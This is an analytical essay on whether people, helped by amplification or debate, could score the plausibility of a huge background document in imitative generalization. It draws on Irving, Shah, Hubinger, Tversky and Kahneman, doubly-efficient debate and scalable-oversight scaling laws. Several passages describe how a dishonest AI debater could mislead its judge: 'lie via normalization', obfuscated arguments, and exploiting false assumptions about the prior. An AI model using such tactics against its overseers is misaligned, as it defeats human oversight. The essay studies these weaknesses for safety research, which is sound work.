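Better searching wouldn't solve the problem facing Barnes's blind labeller, who has to identify dogs from a written z alone. The instructions for detecting edges might fit on a page, so the relevant part of z could be short and easy to find, but the prediction query could still be long because the labeller has to follow the instructions by hand. A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels. A simple edge detector needs nine multiplications for each pixel, or about 450,000 in total. At five seconds each, they would take about 627 hours, and the labeller would then have the result of only one edge detector, still far from detecting anything like an ear.

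The annotated network that Barnes proposes in *Imitative Generalisation* would do this arithmetic. The person would only have to read which parts are active, such as those labelled "fluffy coat", "pointy ears" and "tail". If 20 parts are active and each has a ten-word note, the person would read 200 words. Barnes finds some encouragement in a collection of images showing what individual neurons in vision networks respond to. The OpenAI team that made the collection learned a lot about recognising dog breeds by exploring it.

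The notes shorten the reading, but someone still has to check that they are right. In the husky example, a network whose snow detector is labeled "husky" would fit D just as well as one with a real husky detector. People can't catch this mistake while answering the prediction query, because they must assume that everything in z is true. They have to catch it when they judge how plausible z is.

Notes also work best where people already have the concepts. Everyone knows what a pointy ear is, but a network that predicts how proteins fold may depend on features nobody has named. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a post critical of Christiano's amplification research, gives the invented example of an AI system that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The human supervisor has no idea what that means and so can't evaluate the plan. The tree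 is supposed to unpack such terms into simpler ones, and Christiano expected that one word of a richer language might take many paragraphs of English to explain. If those paragraphs contain unfamiliar terms of their own, the explanation of a single note can grow as long as a textbook, and the person has to study it before answering one query.

Debaters would find it no easier to convey such knowledge. Khan and colleagues point out that stronger models may know things that they can't readily cite or verify with any tool. A debater could quote a note that feature 88 usually indicates a certain fold, and the judge could make a good prediction on D without understanding the feature. But on an unfamiliar protein in D*, the judge would have no independent reason to expect the feature to still indicate that fold. The prediction would depend on how a neural network happens to generalize, as it does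 with the direct predictor.

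## Scoring the plausibility of the whole document

Only the plausibility score can count against a false entry that fits D, such as the snow detector labelled "husky". But the score is much harder to break into questions a person can answer than a prediction is.

*Notes on learning the prior* begins with the most direct reading of the score, in which the prior probability of z is the probability that every statement in z is true. If z consists of statements z1 to zN, then

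P(z) = P(z1) × P(z2 | z1) × P(z3 | z1, z2) × … × P(zN | all the earlier statements)

People can judge the examples in D one at a time because the objective treats them as independent given z. But the statements in z aren't independent, and each factor here involves every statement before it.

Judging one statement at a time is the easiest task to give people, but it barely constrains the score of the whole document. Suppose people give each of 1,000 statements a probability of 0.99. If the statements are independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004, which is a log score of −10.05. If they are either all true or all false, the probability is 0.99 and the log score is −0.01. If they cannot all be true, the probability is zero and the log score is minus infinity. This can happen even when each statement is likely. In a lottery with 100 tickets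 and one winner, "this ticket loses" has a probability of 0.99 for each ticket, yet one of the hundred statements must be false.

### Statements that overlap

Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate and by then a safety researcher at DeepMind, examined this dependence in notes from January 2021. The published version, *Learning the smooth prior*, adds an exchange with Rohin Shah and a commentary by Evan Hubinger, both AI safety researchers. Irving doubts that z can be a long block of text. He expects something more like a generative network that produces statements on request, perhaps with a probability for each.

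Such a network can produce many statements that differ only slightly. One might describe a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. Three others might instead say the dog is very similar to a wolf, replace "large" with "big", or say it is closely related to wolves. A fifth statement might say that tomatoes are usually red. Irving supposes that each has a probability of about 0.9. Any selection of the four husky statements then also has a joint probability of about 0.9, because they are nearly the same claim. Adding the tomato statement lowers it to about 0.8, because huskies and tomatoes have little to do with each other.

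Multiplying all five probabilities gives 0.59. With a hundred versions of the husky statement, multiplying gives about 0.00002, but the right answer is still about 0.8.

One repair is to group statements that mean the same thing and count each group once. Irving calls the obstacle to this the interpolation problem. A neural network typically represents statements as points in a continuous space, so it can produce a series of statements that changes in small steps from the husky statement to the tomato statement. Neighbouring statements are closely related and the two ends are practically independent, but there is no natural place to divide the series into groups.

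*Notes on learning the prior* points to an experiment by Bowman and colleagues that did almost exactly this with a language model. The sentences between two endpoints were nearly always grammatical and often stayed on one topic over short stretches. But the results were messier than Irving's example. In one sequence, the model produced "i can't do it" followed immediately by "i can do it". A z that asserted both would have probability zero, so a network that flips meanings like this would need to attach probabilities to its statements, which makes the score even harder to define.

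Interpolation also rules out the alternative assumption that each statement is related to at most n others, for some small n. The Lovász local lemma, a theorem about large collections of events that each depend on only a few others, uses a similar assumption. It fails here because taking smaller steps along the path yields more than n statements that are all closely related. The number of such statements is limited, since there are finitely many grammatical sentences of a given length, but n has to be small enough for a person to think through, and a network could easily exceed that.

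In Irving's slightly different version of the assumption, each statement should be independent of all the others given its n neighbours. A long run of related statements can satisfy this version. If each statement in a chain depends directly only on the ones beside it, distant statements can still be correlated, but a statement's two neighbours contain all the information that the others provide about it. This version fails if the husky statements are many imperfect descriptions of one underlying fact, because each further description then adds a little information that the n neighbours leave out.

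### Judging a few statements at a time

People form opinions about whole books, and Irving thinks they do this largely by framing an argument around a few statements whose connections are simple enough to think through. With his n-way assumption, he applies this idea to z, hoping that P(z) can be computed from the joint probabilities of groups of n statements. He doesn't say how to compute it, and admits that he is handwaving.

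In some cases the assumption is true. If the statements form a chain, then n = 2 is enough:

P(z) = the product of P(each adjacent pair) ÷ the product of P(each statement except the first and last)

For three statements that each have a probability of 0.9, and adjacent pairs that each have a joint probability of 0.89, this gives 0.89 × 0.89 ÷ 0.9, or 0.88. Irving's example is the Wiener process, a mathematical model of random motion in which earlier and later positions are independent once the position at one moment between them is known. He hopes people could similarly choose statements that isolate a dependence, instead of judging randomly chosen groups.

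The time people spend judging depends largely on how the groups are chosen. If a million statements form a chain, people would judge about a million pairs, which takes about 8 working years at one minute each. If nobody knows which pairs matter, people would have to judge all of the roughly 500 billion pairs, which would take over 4 million working years. So even if the n-way assumption is true, using it is practical only with a good way of choosing the groups.

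It isn't true in general. *Notes on learning the prior* gives a counterexample with one roll of a four-sided die. Each event in the table is a pair of numbers and happens if the die shows either one.

| | Events {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} | Events {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each event | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of any two together | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability of all three together | 1/4 | 0 |

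On the left, a roll of 1 makes all three events happen. On the right, each pair of events has a different number in common, so no roll makes all three happen. The single and pairwise probabilities are the same on both sides, so a formula that uses only those gives the same answer for both and must be wrong for at least one. The log score is −1.39 on the left and minus infinity on the right. A dishonest debater could cite accurate pairwise probabilities to support a false total.

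Judging larger groups doesn't remove the problem. Suppose we toss n fair coins and write a statement for each coin that it landed heads. We then add one more statement, that the number of heads is even. Any n of these n + 1 statements are independent, and each has a probability of 1/2. But the probability that all n + 1 are true is zero if n is odd, and 1 in 2 to the power n if n is even. Someone has to consider the whole set to find out which probability applies.

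Ordinary claims can have the same structure as the die on the right. Irving takes an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics, in which government stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply is inelastic. Suppose z contains both claims and a recommendation to adopt both policies. Any two of these three statements can be true together, but all three can't be true if supply has a single elasticity. A person who checked z two statements at a time would therefore miss the contradiction.

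### Halving the document

Shah thought ordinary debate could estimate P(z). In his example, one debater estimates it as 10⁻³⁰, the product of 10⁻¹³ for the first half of z and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The opponent says the second figure should be 10⁻¹¹, which would make P(z) 10⁻²⁴. They then split the second half and keep halving the disputed part until they disagree about a single sentence. A document of a million sentences takes about 20 halvings, so the judge reads almost none of it.

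At the end, a debater might claim that "a husky is a type of dog" has a probability of 0.99 given everything else in z, because its probability is 0.99 on its own and nothing else in z materially changes that. Irving replied that the protocol seems to assume n = 2. The debaters do the splitting without human help, and the human judges only one or two statements, so the protocol works only if P(z) can be recovered from such judgments.

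Shah then placed the difficulty instead in the last question, which is about the probability of one sentence given all the rest of z. A person can't judge this immediately, so the debate has to continue. He regarded this as standard debate with a large outside source that both sides may quote, and asked why, if debate is impossible here, it wouldn't also be impossible for ordinary questions. Irving answered that debate may work for some questions and fail for others. Neither could describe the rest of such a debate. Irving took this as evidence that a protocol people can judge may not exist, or at least that finding one will take work.

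Quoting would help in simple cases. If a passage elsewhere in z says that "husky" is the name of a sledge, the opponent can quote it and win. Irving's doubt is stronger when no single passage matters much. Suppose each of a million other statements lowers the log probability of the sentence by 0.00001. Together they lower it by 10, which makes the sentence about 22,000 times less likely, but no passage the opponent could quote would change the judge's mind.

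Halving also works poorly when errors are spread thinly across z. In Shah's example, the whole dispute lies in one half of z, and the debaters can follow it down to a single sentence. The estimates of 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻²⁴ differ by 13.8 in natural log. If that difference were spread evenly over a million sentences, the debaters would disagree about whether a single sentence has a probability of 0.99 or 0.990014. A person can't tell which debater is right, even though one of their estimates for z is wrong by a factor of a million.

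### Keeping one debate consistent with another

Irving also describes a strategy he calls "lie via normalization". The probabilities of all the alternatives must add up to one, and the number that scales them to do so is called the normalizing constant. He pictures a closed loop of statements so long that any one debate can cover only part of it. A debater can pretend that whichever part is under discussion is highly probable, even though the claims made around the whole loop are inconsistent.

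In a simple version, exactly one of 100 rival explanations of a disease is correct. A debater defends a different explanation in each debate, always giving it a 30 per cent chance. No single debate looks wrong, but the probabilities add up to 3,000 per cent. Irving argues that for imitative generalization to work, its protocol would have to estimate such totals, roughly by sampling probabilities around the loop and pushing them down if they are consistently too high. Sampling 20 of the 100 explanations would expose this lie. Sampling would be much less reliable if nearly all the excess belonged to a few explanations that the sample missed.

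Irving began his notes expecting that the best version of imitative generalization might reduce to debate with cross-examination, in which a debater questions separate copies of the opponent. By the end he no longer quite believed this, because he thought searching for inconsistencies across all possible conversations would add something new. The term that makes the objective so hard to compute may therefore also be what imitative generalization adds to debate.

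Hubinger proposes getting some of this from debate. Ordinary cross-examination exposes contradictions within a single debate. His "cross-examination of the zeroth debater" also lets one side point out how the other would have answered a different question, before seeing the current one. An opponent could then show that a debater who supports stimulus because supply is elastic would, in another debate, support a higher minimum wage because supply is inelastic.

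The judge still has to be able to see the contradiction. Hubinger acknowledges that a similar method of his, AI safety via market making, can't correct an inconsistency that is too spread out to show to a person. That method assumes that any tree of arguments has a short summary, which he considers very similar to the n-way assumption. Links in the transcript could give the judge access to much more text, but he finds their practical implications very unclear. Somebody also has to find the contradiction first, and a million statements contain about 170 million billion groups of three.

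Shah worried that a sufficiently capable system would eventually find an argument that exploits any false assumption about z. He saw three possible answers: such an argument might not exist or something might block it, a slightly wrong prior might do no harm, or people might be able to increase n as AI systems become more capable. Irving favoured a softened form of the first answer, but acknowledged that the whole scheme might not work.

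He argued that an assumption can be slightly false without giving an intelligent adversary unlimited room to exploit it. Computers round off numbers, but for some calculations mathematicians have proved a limit on the resulting error, so no adversary, however intelligent, can find an input that produces a larger error. A safety margin for the n-way assumption could work the same way, and wouldn't have to grow without end as AI systems improve.

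However, there is a theorem for the rounding errors, and nobody has one for z. The die example shows that the error in the log score can be infinite, so a margin would require some restriction on how statements in z may depend on one another. *Notes on learning the prior* suggests classifying the structures that break the assumption. Developers might then be able to keep them out of z, or prove that any argument relying on them has a much simpler counterargument. In a comment on the essay, Irving added that if a model's reasoning is partly statistical, it can't be conveyed to people without some simplifying assumption. He thought the result could be safe if the gap between the simplified probabilities and what the model observes were smaller than the safety margin, or if the model acted only on knowledge that people can interpret.

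### Comparing two versions of the document

In the husky case, only the ratio of the two guidebooks' probabilities mattered. The same is true of any change that a search proposes to z. Let r be the text that two versions have in common, s the passage in the current version, and t its proposed replacement. Then

P(t and r) ÷ P(s and r) = P(t | r) ÷ P(s | r)

The probability of r and the normalizing constant both cancel, so people compare two passages, which could be quite short, instead of deciding how probable a trillion words are.

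Both probabilities on the right still depend on r. Suppose s is the wolf-like husky entry and t is the snowy one. Considered without r, the odds are a million to one in favour of the wolf-like entry. But a page in r says that the breed names in this collection came from software that sorted the photographs by their background. If that is true, the snowy entry is a much better guess, and someone who compared only the two entries would favour the wrong one.

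The comparison therefore requires people to find which parts of z bear on a passage. This resembles answering a prediction query, and people could use the same methods to find relevant text. This saves work when a change affects a narrow subject, but helps much less when the change redefines a term that appears throughout z or revises a law of physics that thousands of other entries rely on.

Comparisons can also contradict one another. Suppose people consider document A twice as likely as B, B twice as likely as C, and C twice as likely as A. These ratios multiply to eight, but the ratios of real probabilities around any loop must multiply to one. A search that relied on these comparisons could go round the loop forever while appearing to improve z at every step. This is another form of Irving's normalization problem, and a similar repair is to check whether the ratios around closed sequences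 of changes multiply to one and correct the judgments if they don't. People would have to make those extra comparisons, and a sample of loops might miss the inconsistent ones.

### How precise the score has to be

An error in the plausibility score matters only if it exceeds the gap between two documents' totals. When the husky guidebooks fit D equally well, that gap is 13.8, and people can misjudge the million-to-one odds by nearly a factor of a million before the search picks the wrong guidebook. In the variant where the snow guidebook fits slightly better, it gains 11.0 over 500 photographs, which leaves a gap of only 2.8. The sensible guidebook then wins if people put the odds at 100,000 to one, but loses at 50,000 to one.

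With a billion examples in D, an average gain in log probability of 14 billionths per example offsets prior odds of a million to one against a document. Errors in the plausibility score therefore do little harm to claims that D can test. They matter for claims about which D provides little or no evidence, including those that determine how lessons from D carry over to D*.

Scoring each document from scratch would require very precise judgments. Suppose z has a million statements and its total log probability has to be right to within 2.8. If people's errors on different statements are independent, they largely cancel, and each log probability can typically be off by 0.0028. If the errors all go in the same direction, each has to be smaller than 0.0000028, which is the difference between a probability of 0.99 and one of 0.9900028 and is finer than anyone judges ordinary statements. Comparing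 two versions of the document avoids this problem because errors about the shared text cancel, as long as people judge that text the same way in both versions.

A comparison also has to show how much likelier one document is than the other, so that a computer can weigh the difference against the fit to D. A simple vote doesn't show this when the odds are extreme, because people would agree almost unanimously at a thousand to one as well as at a million to one. A series of intermediate documents could help, since twenty steps with odds of two to one multiply to about a million to one. Suppose that people pick the likelier document two times in three at each step. With 100 comparisons per step, or 2,000 in total, the estimated total has a typical error of about 1 on the log scale. At ten minutes per comparison, this takes 333 hours, about two months of one person's work.

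That would be feasible for one important choice between documents but far too much work for every change a search considers, so the scheme would still need a model trained on such comparisons. The calculation also assumes that people disagree only because the odds are close. Someone who prefers confident prose or doesn't understand the passage will cast votes that have little to do with probability, and collecting more such votes doesn't correct this.

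### Whether people can supply the prior

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the scheme because he thought people are very bad at assigning prior probabilities even to fairly simple statements, which he saw as the main reason for having science. He also had no idea, even in theory, how to assign a probability to a conjunction of many big claims. Judging the claims one by one wouldn't work, he argued, because they might interact in arbitrarily complicated ways.

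Barnes replied that science collects evidence and doesn't replace the prior. Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists still prefer the simple and elegant ones. Nobody has a better prior than the best judgment of a person with AI assistance, and if such people believed that a neural network's prior was better, they could choose to use it. She suggested that assistance would help people judge large conjunctions, and that they need only say whether a change makes z more or less plausible. She wasn't sure how serious the obstacle would be in practice.

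Her first reply shows at most that human judgment is the best starting point available, not that it is good enough. Recognising when a network's prior is better is itself a difficult judgment. Psychologists have directly tested whether people can tell if an addition makes a story more or less probable.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied the conjunction rule, the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. Their best-known problem describes Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second answer can't be right, but 85 per cent chose it. When another group rated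 each statement on a nine-point scale, 82 per cent still rated the conjunction higher.

Statistical training helped in the plainest version of the task, where 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error on the rating scale. Knowledge of the subject helped less. When practising physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms, on average 91 per cent considered an unlikely symptom less probable than the same symptom combined with a typical one.

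The test on professional forecasters is closest to scoring z. At a congress in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent. They asked another group how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended, and the average was 0.47 per cent. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the first to mean a suspension without an invasion.

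The invasion gives a reason for the suspension, and the background document z is supposed to contain many such reasons. In another problem, 58 per cent of students thought it more likely that a man was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the researchers applied the age condition to an unrelated man instead, the figure fell to 29 per cent. If people judge z in the same way, adding a plausible cause can raise its score when it ought to lower it. The forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 3.4, or 1.2 on the log scale. If, generously, a dozen additions each had that effect, they would add 14.5 to the score, more than the 13.8 difference between the husky guidebooks.

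AI assistants could easily prevent the most obvious errors. If one document contains everything in another and more, software can prevent it from scoring higher. But most versions of z that a search compares will replace some claims with others, so neither contains the other and this rule doesn't apply. Tversky and Kahneman regarded the conjunction error as a symptom of a wider tendency to overestimate the probability of whatever fits a familiar pattern or comes readily to mind, and the rule doesn't correct that tendency.

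Changing the question can help more. The researchers asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks. 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second group. When the questions asked how many out of 100 men, only 25 per cent did. The share fell to 11 per cent when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting individual cases makes it easier to see that one group includes the other. Other psychologists have argued that counts help largely because the word "probability" has several everyday meanings. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* likewise notes that the correct answer about Linda depends only on the mathematical meanings of "probability" and "and", so her description is irrelevant.

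Better wording would be an easy improvement to imitative generalization. It suits statements about dogs or patients, where people can imagine a hundred cases. It is harder to apply to a claim about how proteins fold, because there aren't a hundred worlds with different chemistry to count.

These experiments don't measure how often people would misjudge z. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and said that the results give no unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. The cause of the errors is also disputed. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that people have coherent beliefs that are merely disturbed by error, but *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) defends roughly that view. Its experiments combined several of each person's estimates so that random noise should cancel. For example, the probabilities of A and of B should have the same sum as the probabilities of "A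 and B" and "A or B". On average, the combined estimates agreed with probability theory, although many people still committed the conjunction fallacy on individual questions.

If that account is right, people's judgments contain better information than their separate answers suggest. *Surprisingly Rational* finds that noise biases estimates in a consistent direction, so asking more people the same question wouldn't recover that information. Developers would have to ask sets of related questions and combine the answers so that the biases cancel. If Tversky and Kahneman are right, even that would fail for documents that tell a good story. On either account, random noise would be a serious problem for absolute scores. An error of one percentage point hardly matters in estimating the chance of rain, but it would hide the difference between one in a million and one in a trillion, the prior probabilities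 of the sensible and the snowy husky guidebooks.

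## What amplification and debate would have to deliver

Imitative generalization relies on human judgment to score the plausibility of a candidate document z, test it on D, and use the chosen z on D*. Once z is too long to read, people do all three with the help of amplification or debate, so any failure of that assistance is a failure of the scheme. Failures are easiest to notice on D, where people can compare their predictions with known answers, although a bad prediction doesn't show whether z or the assistance was at fault. People have no known answers for D*, and no correct plausibility scores to compare theirs with.

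Assistance can also do harm if it helps people use one document better than another. Suppose the two husky guidebooks are equally useful, but the debaters argue more skilfully from the snowy one. The sensible guidebook leads by 13.8, or 0.0138 for each of the 1,000 photographs. That lead disappears if better arguments raise the probability of a correct label with the snowy guidebook from 0.90 to 0.913, although neither guidebook has changed.

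### A higher bar than answering questions

Christiano acknowledged in his 2020 proposal that amplification and debate would have to meet a slightly stricter requirement than usual, which is to implement the right prior as well as give the right answers. He thought this added little, because answering hard questions correctly already requires weighing hypotheses sensibly. But it draws attention to a particularly hard case, and it forces the reasoning into a fixed form, with a probability for z and then predictions that assume z.

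The husky example shows that a debate can rank two guidebooks correctly and still lead the search to the wrong one. Suppose the debate concludes that the sensible guidebook is more plausible, but puts the odds at a thousand to one when they should be a million to one. In the earlier variant with 500 photographs, where the snow guidebook fits slightly better, the search would then pick the snow guidebook.

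The fixed form also makes prediction queries harder. Most of the documents a search considers will be false, and the debaters must still argue faithfully about what each one implies. In an ordinary debate, a lie about the world may contradict a fact that the judge can check. When the judge has to assume the snow guidebook is true, some of those facts no longer count, and the debaters can dispute which ones. For example, if a husky is a picture with a lot of snow, they can dispute whether a dog stops being a husky when it comes indoors.

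### One path or the whole tree

Amplification and debate both divide a large question into a tree of smaller ones. The simplified tree from the discussion of prediction queries has ten billion passages under ten levels of summaries and headings. If a question depends on all of z, full decomposition has to visit all 11 billion nodes, which would take about 93,000 working years at one minute per node. A debate instead follows a single path of 11 nodes from the root to the disputed passage, so the judge needs 11 minutes.

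In practice, the model learns to imitate the answers from each round of amplification, so the person handles only a sample of the nodes. Most of the work moves into training, and the answers depend on whether the model learned the lower levels correctly.

Irving and colleagues found another difference between debate and amplification. If a person can compare two holiday destinations, a two-move debate can find the best of a billion, because the second debater wins by naming a better one than the first. Amplification has to compare destinations in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on for 30 levels. Debate also works when no person could think of the right subquestion, because the opponent has an incentive to find it. Amplification would gain the same advantage if developers trained the part that asks subquestions to expose errors in the answers.

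This depends on the honest debater being able to find the flaw and show it to the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1,729, and the two narrow the dispute to a single inference. The judge may be able to tell that a conclusion follows from three agreed premises without knowing what a "forgetful functor" is. Irving and colleagues admit that readers will feel uneasy about this, and that whether people can reliably judge such inferences is an empirical question.

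That kind of checking suits prediction queries, which are about what follows from z. It helps less with judging plausibility, because a judge who doesn't know what a term means can check an inference that uses it but has little basis for saying how likely the premises are.

### What the judge saves and the debater pays

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the input and the debate transcript a judge has to inspect to decide a yes-or-no question correctly. Its main technique is a form of cross-examination. One debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other either accepts the calculation or points to one step. The judge reads which step it is, then checks its result against its two inputs. For a calculation with s steps, the judge inspects at most log₂(s) + 3 bits.

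| Steps in the calculation | Bits the judge inspects | Results the debater writes down |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 23 | 1 million |
| 1 trillion | 43 | 1 trillion |

As a calculation grows, the judge's work hardly increases, but the debater's work increases as fast as the calculation. The proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the 2026 paper lists as an open problem whether the judge's work stays this small when debaters have realistic limits. For imitative generalization, the debaters' computation matters as much as the judges' wages, because ARC's definition of competitiveness counts it.

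The steps in these proofs are also simple logical operations that everyone has agreed on in advance. Nobody has written down such steps for judging how plausible z is. The n-way assumption would supply them if it were true and people knew which groups of statements to judge. For a chain of a million statements, one debater could list the probability of every pair along with a running total, and the judge would check one entry. Without something like the n-way assumption, the opponent has no agreed calculation in which to point out an error.

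Human judges will need more than 43 bits in any case. Irving told Filan, in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that the original design was clearly wrong to keep the judge silent until the end. Judges need to ask questions and say what they think so that a debater can correct misunderstandings before the verdict. This makes the debate longer, but probably adds far less than reading z would.

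Systems trained by debate may also be weaker than competing systems. Irving and colleagues worried that arguing a case could require a larger model than simply knowing the answer. But they saw reasons for hope, including that looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think.

### What the proofs cover

Irving and colleagues originally showed that for any problem in PSPACE, there is an efficient judge for whom perfect play in a debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, even if the computation takes exponentially long. A judge who can only check a proposed answer, with no opponent to criticise it, is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found.

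The theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, and debaters who play perfectly with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

In principle, the result even covers the normalizing constant that later troubled Irving. Adding up scores over an enormous set of documents is a PSPACE problem, provided the judge can score any one of them. The debaters could state totals for smaller and smaller parts of the set until they disagreed about a single document. But the honest debater would have to know those totals. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 500 words, so no computer could add up all their scores. The judge would also still have to score one document at the end, which is the task that people needed help with.

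Irving and colleagues also described a weakness of debate that resembles the problem of scoring z. When debaters argue about a simulation that involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the overall outcome is extremely improbable. Similarly, a document can consist of reasonable sentences that are very unlikely to all be true. Irving and colleagues thought debate could combine many pieces of evidence when a simple operation such as addition is enough, but they weren't sure it could do so in general.

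#### Arguments that nobody can refute in time

Unlike honest debaters with unlimited computing power, real ones can't find every flaw in an argument. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described what may happen as a result, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) summarize it in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that the honest one would need exponential time to refute.

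Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime because it has no factor in any of a thousand ranges, which together cover every possibility. The opponent can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and for a suitably chosen number no known method on an ordinary computer would find them in a reasonable time. The opponent therefore knows that at least one of the thousand claims is false, but not which one. If only one range contains a factor, a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of identifying the false claim. The dishonest debater can make this argument without knowing where the error is either.

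In this case the opponent could win by explaining the test to the judge. The opponent may have no similar way to refute a misleading argument for z. If one debater presents a million judgments that each sound right, the opponent may have good reason to distrust the total but be unable to find the judgments that conflict. A judge who accepts every argument the opponent fails to refute will give false documents high scores. But rejecting every argument the opponent merely distrusts will also give low scores to large, accurate documents, and z has to be large to compete. Irving and colleagues had warned that debate is useless if a debater can always win by pleading ignorance.

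Christiano moved away from the idea of a z much bigger than the trained network. The reader he was answering thought obfuscated arguments were part of the reason, but couldn't see what special problem they caused for a large z, beyond making debate harder to get right. That alone may be enough of a problem, because a longer z has more places where a flaw could go unnoticed, and a dishonest debater needs only one flaw that the opponent can't find.

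#### Limiting the honest debater's costs

Doubly-efficient debate limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with only slightly more computation than it takes to do the calculation once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant no matter how long the calculation is.

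In one example, an AI system reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Its written instructions include leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. For one study, it estimates a 75% probability that a person would see such a flaw. If the opponent objects, human raters need to examine only that study, and the first system wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

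This requires a written record of the whole calculation that a person with enough time could check from beginning to end. Some prediction queries meet that condition. If z explains how to tell dog breeds apart, an AI system could write down each step from the animal's features to the breed, and people could check whichever step the opponent disputes. Knowledge of how proteins fold may not allow such a record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very powerful systems may perform efficient calculations whose results a person could not check from any record of reasonable length.

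The plausibility score fits less well. The theorem limits the number of human judgments, but the time each one takes grows with the amount of text the person must consider. Estimating the probability of one sentence given everything else in z counts as a single judgment, even though nobody could read the rest of z to make it.

Human judgments also vary from person to person, and small errors in them can add up. The version of the theorem that allows for this therefore limits how sensitive the result can be:

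change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in the probability of any one human judgment

If the error in the final probability can be K times the error in each human judgment, the number of judgments needed grows with K². When the final probability is an average of a thousand judgments, K is about 1, because an error of 0.01 in each moves the average by at most 0.01. When errors accumulate, K can be as large as the number of steps. The method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. For a million steps, K would have to be well below 1,000.

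The log probability of z is a sum over all its statements, so its errors accumulate. If human raters had to settle the earlier dispute over whether a sentence has a probability of 0.99 or 0.990014, they would need to give about 50 million answers just to reduce the sampling error to the size of the difference. The number of judgments can be very large even when it is constant. With K equal to 1, the published protocol draws roughly 20 million samples to check one disputed step, although the constants come from a proof and a practical version could probably use far fewer.

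The theorem also uses human judgment as its standard of correctness. If most people think that a feminist bank teller is more probable than a bank teller, a debate that works perfectly will reproduce that mistake in the prior. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can tolerate people who answer some questions wrongly. The proof therefore doesn't show that debate can meet Christiano's higher bar, which requires the right prior and not just a faithful copy of a flawed one.

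In 2025 the same three researchers published *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which addresses the obfuscated arguments problem. The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues groups it with doubly-efficient debate as work on debaters who have limited computing power and may not know how the judge decides. Both conditions are realistic for imitative generalization. To help with the plausibility score, though, a protocol would have to let an honest debater discredit a wrong total without finding the statements that make it wrong. It would also have to handle errors too small for a person to see in any one statement.

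### When the AI is much stronger than its judge

None of these proofs shows how well assistance works when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. Irving and colleagues tested this in a simple experiment in 2018 with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six of each image's 784 pixels, less than 1 per cent, while the debaters saw the whole image and chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

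In this game the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel once they had revealed it, and Irving and colleagues say debate works only if revealed evidence is reliable in this way. Quotations from z would meet that condition, since software can verify them. But a quotation proves only that z contains a statement, not that the statement is plausible, let alone the whole document.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) tests the gap more directly. It treats oversight as a game between a weaker AI system and a stronger one, and measures both with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 10 points in 11 games. Each AI system has one rating for its general ability and a separate rating for each oversight game. As general ability rises, the rating for a game stays flat while the system is too weak to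 play it, then climbs, and levels off once the system has mastered it.

Engels uses the fitted curves to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor in the next step. Each improved assistant plays much the same role in amplification. The estimated success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability were as follows.

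| Oversight game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Detecting backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| War games | 9.4% |

The rates were even lower when the systems under supervision were stronger. Debate did best by a wide margin, but the games have different rules, and some may be easier than others to win by luck. The figures come from contests between AI systems and don't measure how often an assisted person would misjudge z, but they are evidence against assuming that a method that works with evenly matched systems will keep working as the gap in ability widens. Imitative generalization is meant for wide gaps, because a person who could match the AI system wouldn't need a long z.

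The experiments with human judges in *Confirmation bias* are little more reassuring, because extra assistance brought no overall gain. Irving said in his 2022 interview with Filan that he still hadn't built the full system, with long debates over many rounds, and that most of the major uncertainties remained.

### Whether the reliance is circular

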